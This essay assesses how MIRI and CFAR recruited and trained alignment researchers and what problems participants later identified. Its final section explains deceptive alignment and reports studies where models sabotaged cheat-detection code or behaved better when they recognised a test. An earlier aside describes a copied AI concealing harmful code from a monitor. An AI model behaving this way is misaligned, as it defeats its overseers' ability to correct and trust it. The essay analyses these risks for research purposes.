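MIRI mostly needed engineers who could solve problems they were given, building software for research its leaders had already chosen. But it also hoped they would notice when an important idea was missing. In its 2019 appeal for donations, MIRI asked readers to imagine living before calculus without knowing that anything was missing, and wondered whether a group of friends could put themselves in a good position to notice. Whether the recruits could do this can only be judged from their work, most of which was secret.

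### Research that outsiders couldn't see

In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), executive director Nate Soares announced that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

Soares worried that ideas about how to control AI might also help people make it more powerful. He compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks how large the errors in a calculation could be, and publishing it doesn't speed up other calculations. Probability theory can't classify a picture of a cat by itself, but the people who developed image recognition relied on it. Soares thought MIRI's ideas might turn out like either one, and that nobody could tell in advance which.

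He also thought secrecy improved research. Some MIRI researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas that might be dangerous to share, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. MIRI would also spend less time explaining half-finished thoughts to outsiders. If he was right, the policy may have helped people inside MIRI find problems, while making it nearly impossible for anyone else to confirm that they had.

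Shlegeris split his time about equally between recruiting and technical work, which was mostly private research. In 2019 he said he worried very little about losing criticism from people who wouldn't have studied the work closely anyway. He was more concerned that very committed outsiders would find it harder to contribute.

The policy soon made it harder for MIRI to score its own progress publicly. Scott Garrabrant, who led its more mathematical research, had predicted how much progress it would make in 2018 in five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress. MIRI's published work fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in two. In research on how an AI can model a world that it is part of, he had predicted a 3 but gave the published work a 1. MIRI had kept more of its research private than he expected, so it warned that the scores weren't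 a good guide to its overall progress. It didn't make public predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell how much it would disclose.

Soares wrote at the end of 2019 that progress on the new research was slower than he had expected but steady, and that he expected exciting results reasonably soon. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Some of its staff were leaving, some were trying to rescue it, and others had moved on to different experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said more mildly that MIRI had made less concrete progress than it expected and was scaling the work back.

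Soares didn't know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the theory behind it was wrong, so it would be unfair to conclude that AIRCS had supplied the wrong people. If the theory was wrong, the engineers may have done excellent work on a bad idea. They may also have failed to notice that it was bad, which would count against them as problem-finders. Or one of them may have noticed early and helped persuade Soares to stop. That would be the best result AIRCS could have had, but outsiders couldn't know about it.

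### Why the workshops stopped

The last AIRCS workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020. The pandemic stopped them that spring, but Salamon said in October 2021 that it wasn't the main reason they hadn't resumed after vaccines arrived. MIRI had paid the direct costs and lent researchers because it had research programs to hire for, and it no longer had that reason once it ended those programs. Salamon was interested in running something similar, with less focus on MIRI, if other groups would cover the costs or lend researchers. In 2023 MIRI had no more AIRCS workshops planned, and in 2024 it described the period since 2020 as several years of reorienting and exploring different options.

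MIRI had valued the teaching too, and called AIRCS the best way it knew to start talented people on the path to alignment research. But it stopped paying for the workshops when it no longer needed the engineers. Salamon also agreed that, in the years before the pandemic, about 60% of CFAR's work was serving as a hiring ground for MIRI.

In December 2019, CFAR said it would soon explain, in a document called "2019 Impact Data", how it had arrived at its estimates, including the nine careers it credited partly to AIRCS. It doesn't seem to have published that document, so readers can't check how many different people attended, how many had already applied to MIRI, or what became of applicants who were never invited. The organizers must have known some of this. Shlegeris had one opinion of Milchior before the workshop and another after it. If he had written down his before and after opinions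 of everyone, along with the objections each person raised on the first and last days, MIRI would have had at least a rough idea of whether the four-day workshop in Bodega Bay made people better at finding problems.

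## The MIRI Summer Fellows Program: learning by doing research

MIRI had four days to get to know Milchior at AIRCS, but he had no time there to try any research. The MIRI Summer Fellows Program lasted two to three weeks, and its participants worked on open problems alongside MIRI's researchers. CFAR first ran it for MIRI from 7 to 26 July 2015, two and a half years before the first AIRCS workshop.

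MIRI organized the fellows program in a hurry. According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), fewer than five people in the world had been working on alignment full-time in the summer of 2014. Then Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a conference in Puerto Rico made the subject much more respectable. MIRI had three researchers and wanted to find more people who could do "MIRI-style" research, so it set up the program and six short summer workshops. CFAR announced the program ten weeks before it began and said it would go ahead only with at least 14 good participants. The organizers tested applicants' mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal requirements.

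CFAR had its own reasons for taking the job. CFAR (2015) explained in its annual review that people liked its workshops, but it hadn't shown that it could improve anyone's thinking enough for them to do important work that few others could. Earlier that year it had created a measure of how useful participants were before and after training, then found it too unwieldy and awkward to use regularly. It dropped most of its other goals to prepare for the fellows. MIRI covered the running costs and paid CFAR another $85,000 for its staff's time.

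### The skills on the list

The 2015 announcement promised to improve participants as far as possible in four skills. *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* introduced the 2018 program with the same promise and listed them as follows:

- CFAR's techniques, including advanced material from its workshops for alumni
- the reasoning taught in the Sequences, applied to the foundations of AI and other confusing philosophical problems
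- forecasting how AI will develop and what attempts to make it safe would achieve
- doing technical alignment research while paying attention to one's own habits of thought

*How to make someone who has a shot at creating technical foundations*, an undated collection of notes with remarks by "Anna" and "Eliezer", has a whole section on a skill missing from this list, finding flaws in alignment plans. This is probably the "highly incoherent" working document that CFAR linked to when it described what it had tried to teach the fellows. The notes call the skill pressure-pointing, or finding the place where a theory will fail, and say it is overwhelmingly important because nearly everyone in the field claims that their latest trick solves the whole problem.

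The notes suggest roughly these steps:

1. Try the idea on a standard example, such as an AI built to make as many diamonds as possible.
2. If nothing seems to go wrong, suppose you learned for a fact that the idea had failed, and ask what you would then believe.
3. Imagine what somebody who rejects the idea would say.
4. Check whether the criticism is true, and look for an answer to it.
5. Repair the idea, and make sure the repaired version still has the properties that made it attractive.
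6. Ask whether you have found the flaw that is hardest to repair or have seized on a technicality.

The second step resembles Murphyjitsu but lacks the stopping rule that let the engineer with the copied AI finish too early. Pressure-pointing would require her to assume the failure had happened and explain how harmful code got past a monitor that had caught every planted example. One of the few remaining explanations is that the copy noticed the code and did not report it.

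The notes also warn against finding fault with everything. A good critic sometimes runs out of objections and concludes that an idea is right. The notes describe problem-finding much better than any of the public announcements do. But CFAR had just given up its before-and-after measure, so it had no obvious way to tell whether the fellows got better at finding problems.

### Sixteen days in 2016

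The second program ran from 19 June to 4 July 2016. *Four free CFAR programs on applied rationality and AI safety* advertised it to people with strong mathematical backgrounds who wanted to do technical safety research. Fourteen people attended, including undergraduates, startup founders and assistant professors. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) divides the program into four phases.

**CFAR retreat, four days.** The fellows learned CFAR's techniques and then had a day off.

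**Course in MIRI's research agenda, two days.** MIRI introduced the problems that it considered important and the progress it had made on them.

The fellows spent three days working together on research topics, in the style of MIRI's existing research workshops, and then had another day off.

Participants spent the other three days practising Philip Tetlock's style of forecasting, talking one-to-one with MIRI's researchers, discussing security mindset, and planning research and collaborations for after the program.

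Fellows therefore spent only three of the 16 days on joint research, fewer than on CFAR's techniques. That is enough time to get stuck on a problem and perhaps try a second approach, but rarely enough to learn that the problem was a poor choice. The last phase may have helped fellows more with finding problems, since they could discuss a half-formed worry privately with a researcher. MIRI said the program was mainly meant to develop "new problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions" and give a crash course in MIRI's current projects.

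### What a fellow might be asked to solve

Most of MIRI's research at the time was in agent foundations. An agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, and agent foundations is the attempt to define mathematically what it means for a machine to reason and choose well. MIRI thought engineers would have trouble making a very capable AI reliable if nobody could say what reliable reasoning was.

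*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda, lists four problems under reliable design: how an agent should model the world, how it should make decisions, how it can trust the reasoning of a successor smarter than itself, and how it should handle uncertainty about mathematics, which MIRI calls logical uncertainty. The agenda also covers designs that tolerate their makers' errors and ways for a machine to learn what people value. The 2018 fellows had a crash course in logical uncertainty.

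Probability theory works well for an unrolled die but poorly for a distant digit of π, such as the one in position 10³⁰. Nobody knows this digit, but the definition of π already determines it. In standard probability theory, anything that follows logically from what a reasoner knows has probability 1, so the ideal reasoner must be certain of the right digit. A sensible person who can't do the calculation gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 0.1. The theory doesn't explain why this is a good answer, or how to find good answers to harder questions.

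An AI would face such questions constantly. If it considers replacing part of its own program, it may need to predict what the new version will do without being able to run it on every possible input. The program's behavior is already a settled mathematical fact, but the AI has to make a reasonable guess about it.

MIRI (2016) describes two rules that such guesses should obey. The first is that they should respect known logical relationships. A computation can't output both a 3 and a 7, so the two probabilities must satisfy

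P(output is 3) + P(output is 7) ≤ 1

even if the reasoner has no idea what the output is. The second rule is that guesses should follow observed patterns. Someone who has seen enough digits of π should come to expect 3 and 8 equally often, without waiting for a proof.

A reasoner can follow one of these rules and break the other. If it always gives the digit 3 a probability of 1 and the other digits 0, its probabilities add up correctly, but it will be wrong about nine times out of ten. Another reasoner might look only at how often similar claims have turned out to be true. If it compares "the digit is odd" with one group of past claims and "the digit is even" with another, and 60% of each group were true, its probabilities will add up to 120%.

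MIRI's researchers found one algorithm that satisfied the first rule and another that satisfied the second, but the two approaches seemed incompatible. They next needed to find a single algorithm that satisfied both. Scott Garrabrant, a 2015 fellow, later led the work on logical induction, MIRI's solution.

A mathematical problem like this gives students a quick and impartial way to find out that they are wrong, which the essays and the CFAR workshops mostly lacked. At a MIRI workshop in 2015, Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about another part of agent foundations. Somebody revised it, and Sam Eisenstat then showed that both versions were false, so nobody needed Yudkowsky's opinion to settle the matter.

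But this correction applies only to answers. By the time a fellow saw the problem of logical uncertainty, other people had noticed that probability theory breaks down for real machines, argued that this matters for alignment, and written down what a solution should look like. A fellow could do brilliant work on the two rules without being able to do any of that. The program trained fellows to solve problems more directly than it trained them to find problems, though the skills overlap, since dividing a vague problem into two precise ones takes some of the same judgment. A fellow might also have asked whether solving logical uncertainty would improve the safety of any AI that people were likely to build. That would have been an excellent question, but one that a counterexample couldn't settle in an afternoon.

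### The researchers MIRI hired

MIRI credits the 2015 program with one full-time and two part-time researchers but doesn't name them. The full-time researcher must be Garrabrant, who joined in December 2015. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that MIRI was hiring him and Mihály Bárász, and MIRI later credited both job offers to the summer workshops and the fellows program together. Bárász had not yet started when MIRI wrote its review of 2015.

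One of the part-time researchers was probably Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student in logic at Berkeley. He attended the program and worked for MIRI as a research associate, a paid position for people based elsewhere. He helped with Garrabrant's research and helped prepare MIRI's papers.

According to case studies by CFAR (2017), Garrabrant had made progress on some of MIRI's problems before the program, as a doctoral student in Los Angeles. He was deciding between MIRI and a postdoctoral position in combinatorics, and the program persuaded him to choose MIRI and finish his doctorate in five months. He guesses that without it he would most likely have joined half a year later. Benson-Tilsen was already interested in AI safety but had assumed that he needed several more years of education before he could contribute. He says the program made him realize he didn't have to wait for permission.

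Soares, who by then ran MIRI, called the 2015 program "a resounding success" and said that many participants had gained new skills. One participant disagreed in the comments on CFAR's review, saying that they didn't feel they had gained any and that it wasn't clear to them that anyone else had. In their view, people had learned about new ideas, used skills they already had, become convinced of various positions and made friends, which was more than enough to explain why MIRI hired some of them.

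Soares conceded in his reply that he wasn't claiming the program had developed skill in everyone, "nor even in the median participant". He had expected it to nudge a few people towards alignment research, so he was delighted that it had caused at least one very talented person to become an alignment researcher. This is a reasonable standard for a program aimed at a few exceptional people. But his evidence is about what people decided to do, and Garrabrant could have made the same decision after three weeks in good company without any lessons.

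CFAR's case studies contain slightly better evidence of learning. Benson-Tilsen credits CFAR with improving his research, and says that becoming better at thinking about the big picture has been essential to his work on AI safety. Garrabrant says he spends more time reflecting on how he does research, and once used a version of double crux on himself to find a new way to think about a research question. Finding a new way to think about a question is close to problem-finding. However, the case studies don't include the participant who noticed no new skills. CFAR chose these people because they were doing relevant work, and published their stories to show its own influence.

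The foundation Open Philanthropy also judged the program mainly by recruitment. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes the foundation's opinion that CFAR had made only limited improvements in two years. The foundation saw the 2015 program as a possible exception, which it understood to have been relatively successful at finding staff for MIRI.

### Changes up to 2019

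In 2018 the program ran for 18 days as the AI Summer Fellows Program, with more places than before. Its dates overlapped with three big AI conferences. One researcher replied to the announcement that he would otherwise have been interested in attending, and the organizers said that academic calendars and staff schedules had left them little choice. The program probably lost some applicants from mainstream machine learning because of the overlap, and they were the people most likely to question whether agent foundations was the right place to start.

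In 2019 the program returned to its old name and to 16 days, and MIRI rewrote its four aims. Fellows would now learn about the main disagreements among leaders in the field and practise judging other people's alignment proposals. The research aim included criticizing one's own mental tools, explaining results to others, and finding a good question, which the 2018 list hadn't mentioned.

The program seems to have changed less than its aims. It still consisted of an overview of CFAR's material, an introduction to MIRI's view of AI safety, and several days of research on open questions with MIRI's staff. Colm, a MIRI staff member who answered applicants' questions, said it involved more mathematics than AIRCS and was aimed more at people interested in parts of "embedded agency". This was MIRI's newer name for many of the problems in agent foundations, which arise because an agent is part of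 the world it reasons about. MIRI was still looking for people who liked its research questions, though it wanted thinkers who could find their own.

On their writing day, 22 August 2019, the fellows could write whatever they liked for LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment research. Ben Pace, who worked on both sites, counted 34 posts in less than 24 hours, up from 28 the year before. The posts' subjects included decision theory, logical induction, what makes something an agent, and how to build an AI that accepts correction.

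The writing day came closer to practising problem-finding than the research days did, because nobody assigned a question. It could also have been a fairly good test of that skill if judges had counted how many of the 34 posts described a serious problem nobody had raised before, but nobody seems to have published such a count. The number of posts alone is weak evidence of it, since a person can write a clear and useful post in a day about a problem that has been known for years. The fellows had also just spent nearly two weeks hearing what MIRI thought was important, so the topics they chose may have reflected MIRI's interests.

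### Three days of research and five years

Scientists have long passed on research judgment through apprenticeship. In *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman found that 48 of the 92 Nobel laureates who had done their prizewinning research in the United States by 1972 had worked under older laureates as students or junior colleagues. The laureates she interviewed said that facts were the least of what they had learned. They had picked up standards for good work and a sense of which problems mattered, which sounds a lot like what MIRI hoped to pass on. But famous scientists can choose the most promising students, and ambitious students look for famous scientists, so selection could explain much of the pattern.

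Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, found a clever way to reduce this problem. They used records of who had trained whom for nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published more than a million papers between 1960 and 2017. They compared students whose mentors won a major prize only after training them with students whose mentors had similar records and reputations at the time but never won. Since nobody knew who would win, the future prizewinners shouldn't have attracted better students.

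The students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, join the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field. They were also more likely to pioneer their own research topics. The most successful students tended not to follow their mentors' topics, and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with them. Ma and colleagues conclude that the mentors passed on a skill that didn't show up in their records.

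This is probably the best evidence that people can teach something like research judgment, though it isn't conclusive. A mentor who wins a prize can later nominate former students and introduce them to influential people. Some students may have recognized an exceptional scientist before the prize committees did. Strong students may also be more willing to leave their mentor's topic, so their independence may be a sign of ability rather than a cause of success.

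The apprenticeships in these studies usually lasted years. A doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour a week, 45 weeks a year, has had 225 hours of conversation after five years. Three eight-hour days of joint research come to 24 hours. The fellows also talked to researchers over meals and in the evenings, so the difference may be smaller than these figures suggest. But a doctoral student can choose a question in October, discover in March that it was a bad one, and ask the supervisor what they should have noticed. Judgment about research problems seems to need this kind of feedback, which a two-week program can't provide, however intense it is.

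The finding about independence is awkward for MIRI in another way, because the institute looked for people who could do its style of research, taught them its agenda and hired the best to work on it. This made sense for an institute with three researchers and a long list of unsolved problems. But if students do best when they leave their mentor's topic, a program meant to produce people who notice what MIRI has missed should probably have encouraged fellows to spend less time on MIRI's questions.

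Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen got something like an apprenticeship, but mostly after the summer of 2015, by working with MIRI's researchers for months or years. The other fellows went home after three weeks.

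## Careers after the programs and how much the programs caused

In May 2016, CFAR surveyed everyone who had attended its programs, asking whether they were doing more good because of CFAR and, if so, what they were doing differently. It sent out a fuller version in June 2017. In 2019, it instead started with people who already had jobs in alignment and counted how many of them had been to a workshop.

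| Date | Whom CFAR looked at | Who judged, and how | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 894 alumni, about half of whom answered the survey | Staff read the answers and sorted them by hand | 159 on a better path because of CFAR |
| Summer 2017 | 29 alumni with especially valuable work | Staff asked each for a 20-minute interview | 22 profiles, 12 of people in AI safety |
| December 2019 | 66 technical alignment researchers at five organizations | Staff estimate | 38 had attended a workshop; workshops helped cause at least 15 of the careers |
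| December 2019 | AIRCS graduates | Staff estimate | 12 jobs or internships in technical safety; AIRCS helped cause 9 |

Most of the 159 alumni CFAR counted were not alignment researchers. CFAR included people only if it judged that their current path was high-impact and substantially better than their old one, and that CFAR had played a significant role in the change. A donation of $5,000 to effective charities could be enough, and donors were the largest group, with 32 people. Only 15 had worked at MIRI or collaborated with it. Another 28 had taken concrete steps towards a career in technical AI safety but had no job in the field yet. The total may still be too low, because half the alumni never replied and about a quarter of those who did gave too little detail for staff to judge.

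The interviews were better designed than the survey. Staff asked alumni what "counterfactual you" would be doing in a world without CFAR. If asked whether CFAR had helped, people will tend to say yes out of politeness, but the natural polite answer to the counterfactual question is that they would be doing something valuable anyway.

For the 2019 count, CFAR (2019) chose researchers from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 (58%) had attended a workshop, which shows how well connected CFAR was in a very small field. But most of MIRI's staff had attended one, and CFAR didn't say how many of the 38 attended before they got their jobs. It also admitted that neither its staff nor the participants were much good at predicting what would have happened without CFAR.

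### What the recruits thought

According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), the institute's research team grew from three people to six in 2015. Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant joined, while Soares moved to a non-research role. Critch had helped found CFAR, and the other three had attended its programs. In January 2017, CFAR published case studies that included the researchers' guesses about what they would have done without CFAR.

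LaVictoire went to a workshop in 2012, while undecided between an academic career and a job as a data scientist. He thought CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%, though he didn't expect to be well calibrated on such a question. Taylor had planned to do machine learning research at Google, and spent much of her workshop in January 2015 thinking about her career. She guessed she would probably have joined MIRI eventually anyway, but put the chance that she never would have at 10% to 50%. Garrabrant thought he would most likely have arrived half a year later.

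CFAR's boldest claim was about its role in founding the Future of Life Institute. Four of the institute's five founders were CFAR alumni, and one of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, called CFAR "instrumental" in the institute's birth. Victoria Krakovna, another founder, had attended a forerunner of the CFAR workshops in 2011 and then joined the rationalist community in Boston. She met Tegmark and the investor Jaan Tallinn when they visited her group house in 2013. Members of the Boston community later did much of the volunteer work for the institute's conference in Puerto Rico.

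Krakovna guessed that without the rationality community the institute probably wouldn't have existed in the same form, and that the conference might not have happened. She also thought some of the founders would have started another project to reduce existential risk. Tegmark and Tallinn had already worked together on a conference in 2011. CFAR does seem to have contributed, mostly by getting people to meet, and this may have mattered more than all its placements.

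### A rough calculation

These guesses make it possible to estimate how many of the 15 careers CFAR actually caused. Imagine 100 people in LaVictoire's position. With CFAR around, 60 of them join MIRI, and without it 30 do. If CFAR put nobody off, the share of those 60 who owe their careers to it is

(60 − 30) / 60 = 50%

Taylor's lowest guess corresponds to 10%. The table applies both figures to all 15 careers and assumes that each career lasts ten years and that everyone else would have started somewhat later without CFAR. These assumptions are illustrative, and the one-year delay in the high case is longer than Garrabrant's guess.

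| | Low assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a person would never have entered the field | 10% | 50% |
| Additional researchers, out of 15 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Delay avoided for each of the others | 6 months | 1 year |
| Additional years of research, out of 150 | about 22 | about 83 |

The true figure could lie outside this range. CFAR said workshops had played a part in at least 15 careers, so it may have missed some. But the guesses come from people whose stories CFAR chose to publish, and some AIRCS graduates had already left their new positions, so ten years is probably generous.

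A program's effect also depends on whom the employer would have hired otherwise. If a CFAR participant takes the only opening at DeepMind, and DeepMind would otherwise have hired somebody equally good, CFAR has changed who does the work without adding a researcher. Soares thought this didn't apply to MIRI between 2013 and 2016, because if one of its researchers hadn't come, the team would most likely have been smaller.

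The calculation also leaves out people whom CFAR led away from better work. CFAR acknowledged that its interviews would tend to miss them, because it had only approached alumni who were doing well.

### Hiring people who already looked suited to the work

Even if the programs added 7.5 researchers to the field, those researchers could have joined without learning anything about how to find flaws. All 12 of the AI safety alumni whom CFAR profiled in 2017 knew about the subject before they attended, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. Staff had recognized most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived. In the larger survey, 32% of respondents from the rationalist or effective altruism communities met CFAR's three conditions, compared with 14% of other respondents.

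By CFAR's own ratings, programs with an AI focus, including MSFP, had roughly 3.3 times as much impact per participant as ordinary workshops. The AI programs may have taught better, but they also admitted people who wanted to work on AI. CFAR warned against assuming that the factors that predicted success had caused it.

The people MIRI hired later also already had impressive records. MIRI (2019) introduced four new colleagues in its fundraising appeal. Evan Hubinger had interned at OpenAI, Jeremy Schlatter had been an engineer there, and Rafe Kennedy had been doing independent research on existential risk. Seraphina Nix was still finishing her degree but had worked on teaching neural networks high school mathematics.

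Whether participants got jobs at MIRI also depended partly on the organizers, because MIRI helped run AIRCS and MSFP, chose whom to admit, and then chose whom to hire. If MIRI had raised enough money in 2018 to hire twice as many people, AIRCS would have looked more successful even if participants had learned no more. A participant who found and explained a fatal flaw in MIRI's research, then returned to a job at a bank, would not have been counted as a success. CFAR recognized part of this problem and warned that it was especially likely to underrate alumni whose worldview differed from its own.

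The changes alumni reported to CFAR were mostly in their careers and motivation. They had become more willing to consider unusual options, such as finishing their degrees early, or could think about extinction without feeling overwhelmed. Some had found jobs through people they met. Taylor described something closer to a research skill. When stuck, she used a technique she had learned through CFAR, asking herself questions like "Why do I even think this is possible?" and waiting to see what thoughts came up. She estimated that CFAR had made her 15% to 20% more productive, and Soares credited it with 5% to 10% of MIRI's research output. These numbers are guesses, and CFAR found improvements in skill harder to estimate than career changes.

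### What 217 people said had helped them

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take a survey about what had influenced them. Most worked or wanted to work on the long-term future, including AI safety, biosecurity and building the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy and its advisers had chosen people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good, rather than starting from any one program's alumni. Open Philanthropy offered $200 for the questionnaire, which took about three hours, and 217 people completed it. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Eli Rose, 2021) reports that 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities.

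Open Philanthropy first asked respondents to choose the four most important factors, of any kind, that had made them likely to do more good than otherwise similar people, such as their siblings or classmates. Respondents then rated 34 organizations, writings and meeting places, and picked the three that had helped them most. The foundation also weighted each person's answers by its own guess at the value of their career.

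Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists Yudkowsky's works among the influences that did well on several measures, along with the books of Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer and the career advice group 80,000 Hours. It puts CFAR and LessWrong in a second tier because their results depended more on how the foundation asked the question. MIRI is in neither group. When someone named AIRCS or MSFP, the foundation split the credit equally between MIRI and CFAR, as Salamon had recommended. MIRI may still have mattered a good deal, since the foundation published only the best results and counted Yudkowsky's writing separately.

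CFAR was in the second tier of influences, but fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents listed it among their four main factors. Answers varied so much that this was enough for fourth place among named influences when every respondent counted equally. About 62% of the factors people listed were not specific people, organizations, writings or meeting places.

The high response rate means the survey gives a fairly good picture of the people the foundation invited, but their memories are less reliable. When the foundation closely checked 50 respondents' answers, about a fifth had named one organization or work as a main factor but later chose a different one over it. Leaders of CFAR and MIRI also gave feedback on the questionnaire.

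The choice of respondents is a bigger limitation. Rose calls the results "primarily data about success stories", which leave out people who gave up or never started. Rationalist groups and writings drew more negative reactions than the others on average, and anyone they had driven away completely wouldn't have been in the sample. The survey also asked about doing good in general, so a biologist who read the Sequences and went on to work on pandemics would count in Yudkowsky's favor even with no involvement in alignment.

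### What funders thought

Open Philanthropy was lukewarm about CFAR's progress but still gave money. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists a $340,000 grant in May 2017 for a European summer program on rationality.

The most detailed public judgment comes from Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong and helped choose grants for the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund's April 2019 grant report includes $150,000 for CFAR, the largest of 21 grants. Habryka disclosed that he worked in the same building as CFAR and was technically its employee, because LessWrong received administrative support from CFAR.

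He thought the introductory workshops had done good by spreading standards for careful argument, making some participants considerably more competent, and drawing people into the network working on existential risk. Only the gain in competence is teaching in the ordinary sense, and he offered no measurements of it. He cared most about the standards of argument because, he wrote, the case for AI risk is hard to test by experiment, so it needed a group of people who could judge it by other means.

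Habryka doubted that CFAR could keep this up. Many of its early staff had left, and those who remained didn't seem very interested in the introductory workshops. He thought the original team had taught accurate thinking mainly through conversation and example, while the classes focused on personal productivity. If so, new instructors could teach every class in the handbook without passing on what he valued most. He recommended the grant partly because CFAR might otherwise have had to lay off many of its staff.

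In August 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund recommended another $150,000 for CFAR but didn't pay it. The fund's *August 2019* (2019) grant report lists CFAR among applicants who had found other money or changed their plans.

Habryka also praised Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and wrote that a substantial number of the community's top people had joined through it. Some of the credit given to Yudkowsky's works in the 2020 survey may therefore belong to the novel rather than the Sequences.

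Another reviewer, who compared AI safety charities for donors in 2019, thought AIRCS was a very valuable way for technically talented people to enter the field. Given this praise, a reader asked why the reviewer hadn't assessed CFAR separately.

### Was CFAR a recruiting channel for MIRI?

In October 2021, people on LessWrong argued over the claim that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI. A former staff member replied that between 2015 and 2018 it mostly wasn't, in its effort, programs or teaching. The staff member said that CFAR had run a few programs for that purpose, such as MSFP, and had looked for promising people at the others. They also said that AIRCS began as a fairly independent project and grew into one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. Another insider, quoted earlier, had called the AIRCS workshops recruitment programs.

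CFAR's published figures suggest that both were right, but about different years. In 2017, CFAR reported that about one in nine of its programs had included an AI safety focus and that fewer than a tenth of its 159 success stories had worked with MIRI. In 2018 and 2019, about half of its workshop output went into recruiting and training people for technical safety research. That share is close to 60%, although some of those people went to organizations other than MIRI.

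CFAR's staff saw recruiting as only part of their purpose. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, Salamon wrote that they did a lot of it but wouldn't be happy doing only that. Adam Scholl described CFAR as being "in the business of helping create scientists". Salamon added that a good number of AI safety scientists gave CFAR some credit for how they did their work.

In December 2019, CFAR told donors that its impact had disproportionately benefited MIRI's research, and that anyone who thought this research had little value should lower their estimate of CFAR's value accordingly.

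## New alignment problems found by participants

People can work at MIRI for years without noticing a flaw that everybody else has missed, so a more direct test of the programs is whether their participants described problems that nobody had described before. The best candidate for such a problem comes from a paper that grew out of the 2018 fellows program.

### A goal that nobody chose

To train a neural network, programmers choose a way to score its behavior, and a training process adjusts the numbers inside the network until it scores well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains why the finished network may not be trying to get a high score.

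In one of their examples, an AI learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red. Two different goals then fit the training equally well:

O_base = 1 if the AI reaches a door, 0 otherwise

O_alt = 1 if the AI reaches something red, 0 otherwise

The programmers reward O_base, but an AI pursuing O_alt would earn the same reward in every training maze. If they later put it in a maze with blue doors and some red chairs, it might head for a chair. It would still solve mazes very well, but for the wrong purpose. An AI that had failed to learn would get lost, and somebody would notice.

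Hubinger and colleagues call a system an "optimizer" only if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on a goal represented inside it, so not every network has a goal in this sense. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. They call a trained network that does its own searching a mesa-optimizer, taking "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Inner alignment is the problem of matching the mesa-optimizer's goal to the training goal. Outer alignment is the more familiar problem of choosing a training goal that matches what the programmers want.

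Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump is a failure of outer alignment. The maze plan doesn't have this problem, because reaching a door is exactly what the programmers want.

Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why training on more varied mazes might not fix the problem. In his version, a green arrow marks the exit of every training maze, and the AI has learned to go to the arrow. The programmers add mazes with the arrow somewhere else and keep training until the AI always reaches the exit. Training may have replaced its goal with the right one, or the AI may have learned to work out what its trainers want and to care about that. But it may also still want the arrow. If it has worked out that it is in training and that going to the arrow would cause training to change its goal, it will go to the exit for as long as training lasts. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

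All three versions get a perfect score, so the extra training could hide a failure that was previously visible. This is a serious objection to an obvious safety plan, and the part of the paper that most resembles problem-finding.

It is much less clear how likely such deception is. On AXRP, Hubinger borrowed an analogy from Buck Shlegeris in which God selects people by how well they follow the Bible. Jesus already shares God's goals, and Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says. Blaise Pascal cares about neither God nor the Bible, but follows it because he knows he is being judged. A Pascal could want practically anything, so there are far more possible Pascals than possible Jesuses. Training doesn't pick systems at random, though, and Hubinger treated this count only as a naive starting point.

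The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a harder objection by asking why an AI would come to care about what happens after its next adjustment, since training rewards it for what it does in the current attempt. Hubinger gave the example of an AI that wants red things and discovers that later attempts contain red things too. He said it would probably want those as well, because ignoring them would require an extra distinction that there was no reason for training to produce. He called this argument hand-wavy and said the question was wide open.

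Later experiments produced some of the predicted behavior. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game in which a coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, including Hubinger, found that a language model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in other situations, and sometimes tried to sabotage code for detecting cheating. The same year, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to act covertly. Covert actions became much rarer, but the models also recognized more often that they were being tested, which seemed to explain part of the improvement.

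These results make it much harder to dismiss the general worry that good behavior in training might not last. None of them shows a network searching for ways to reach a goal stored inside it, which the 2019 definition requires. The researchers also built situations in which they expected trouble, so the results don't show how often it would arise otherwise. But with these results, the case for the problem's importance no longer depends on the opinions of people at MIRI.

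### What the fellows had already heard

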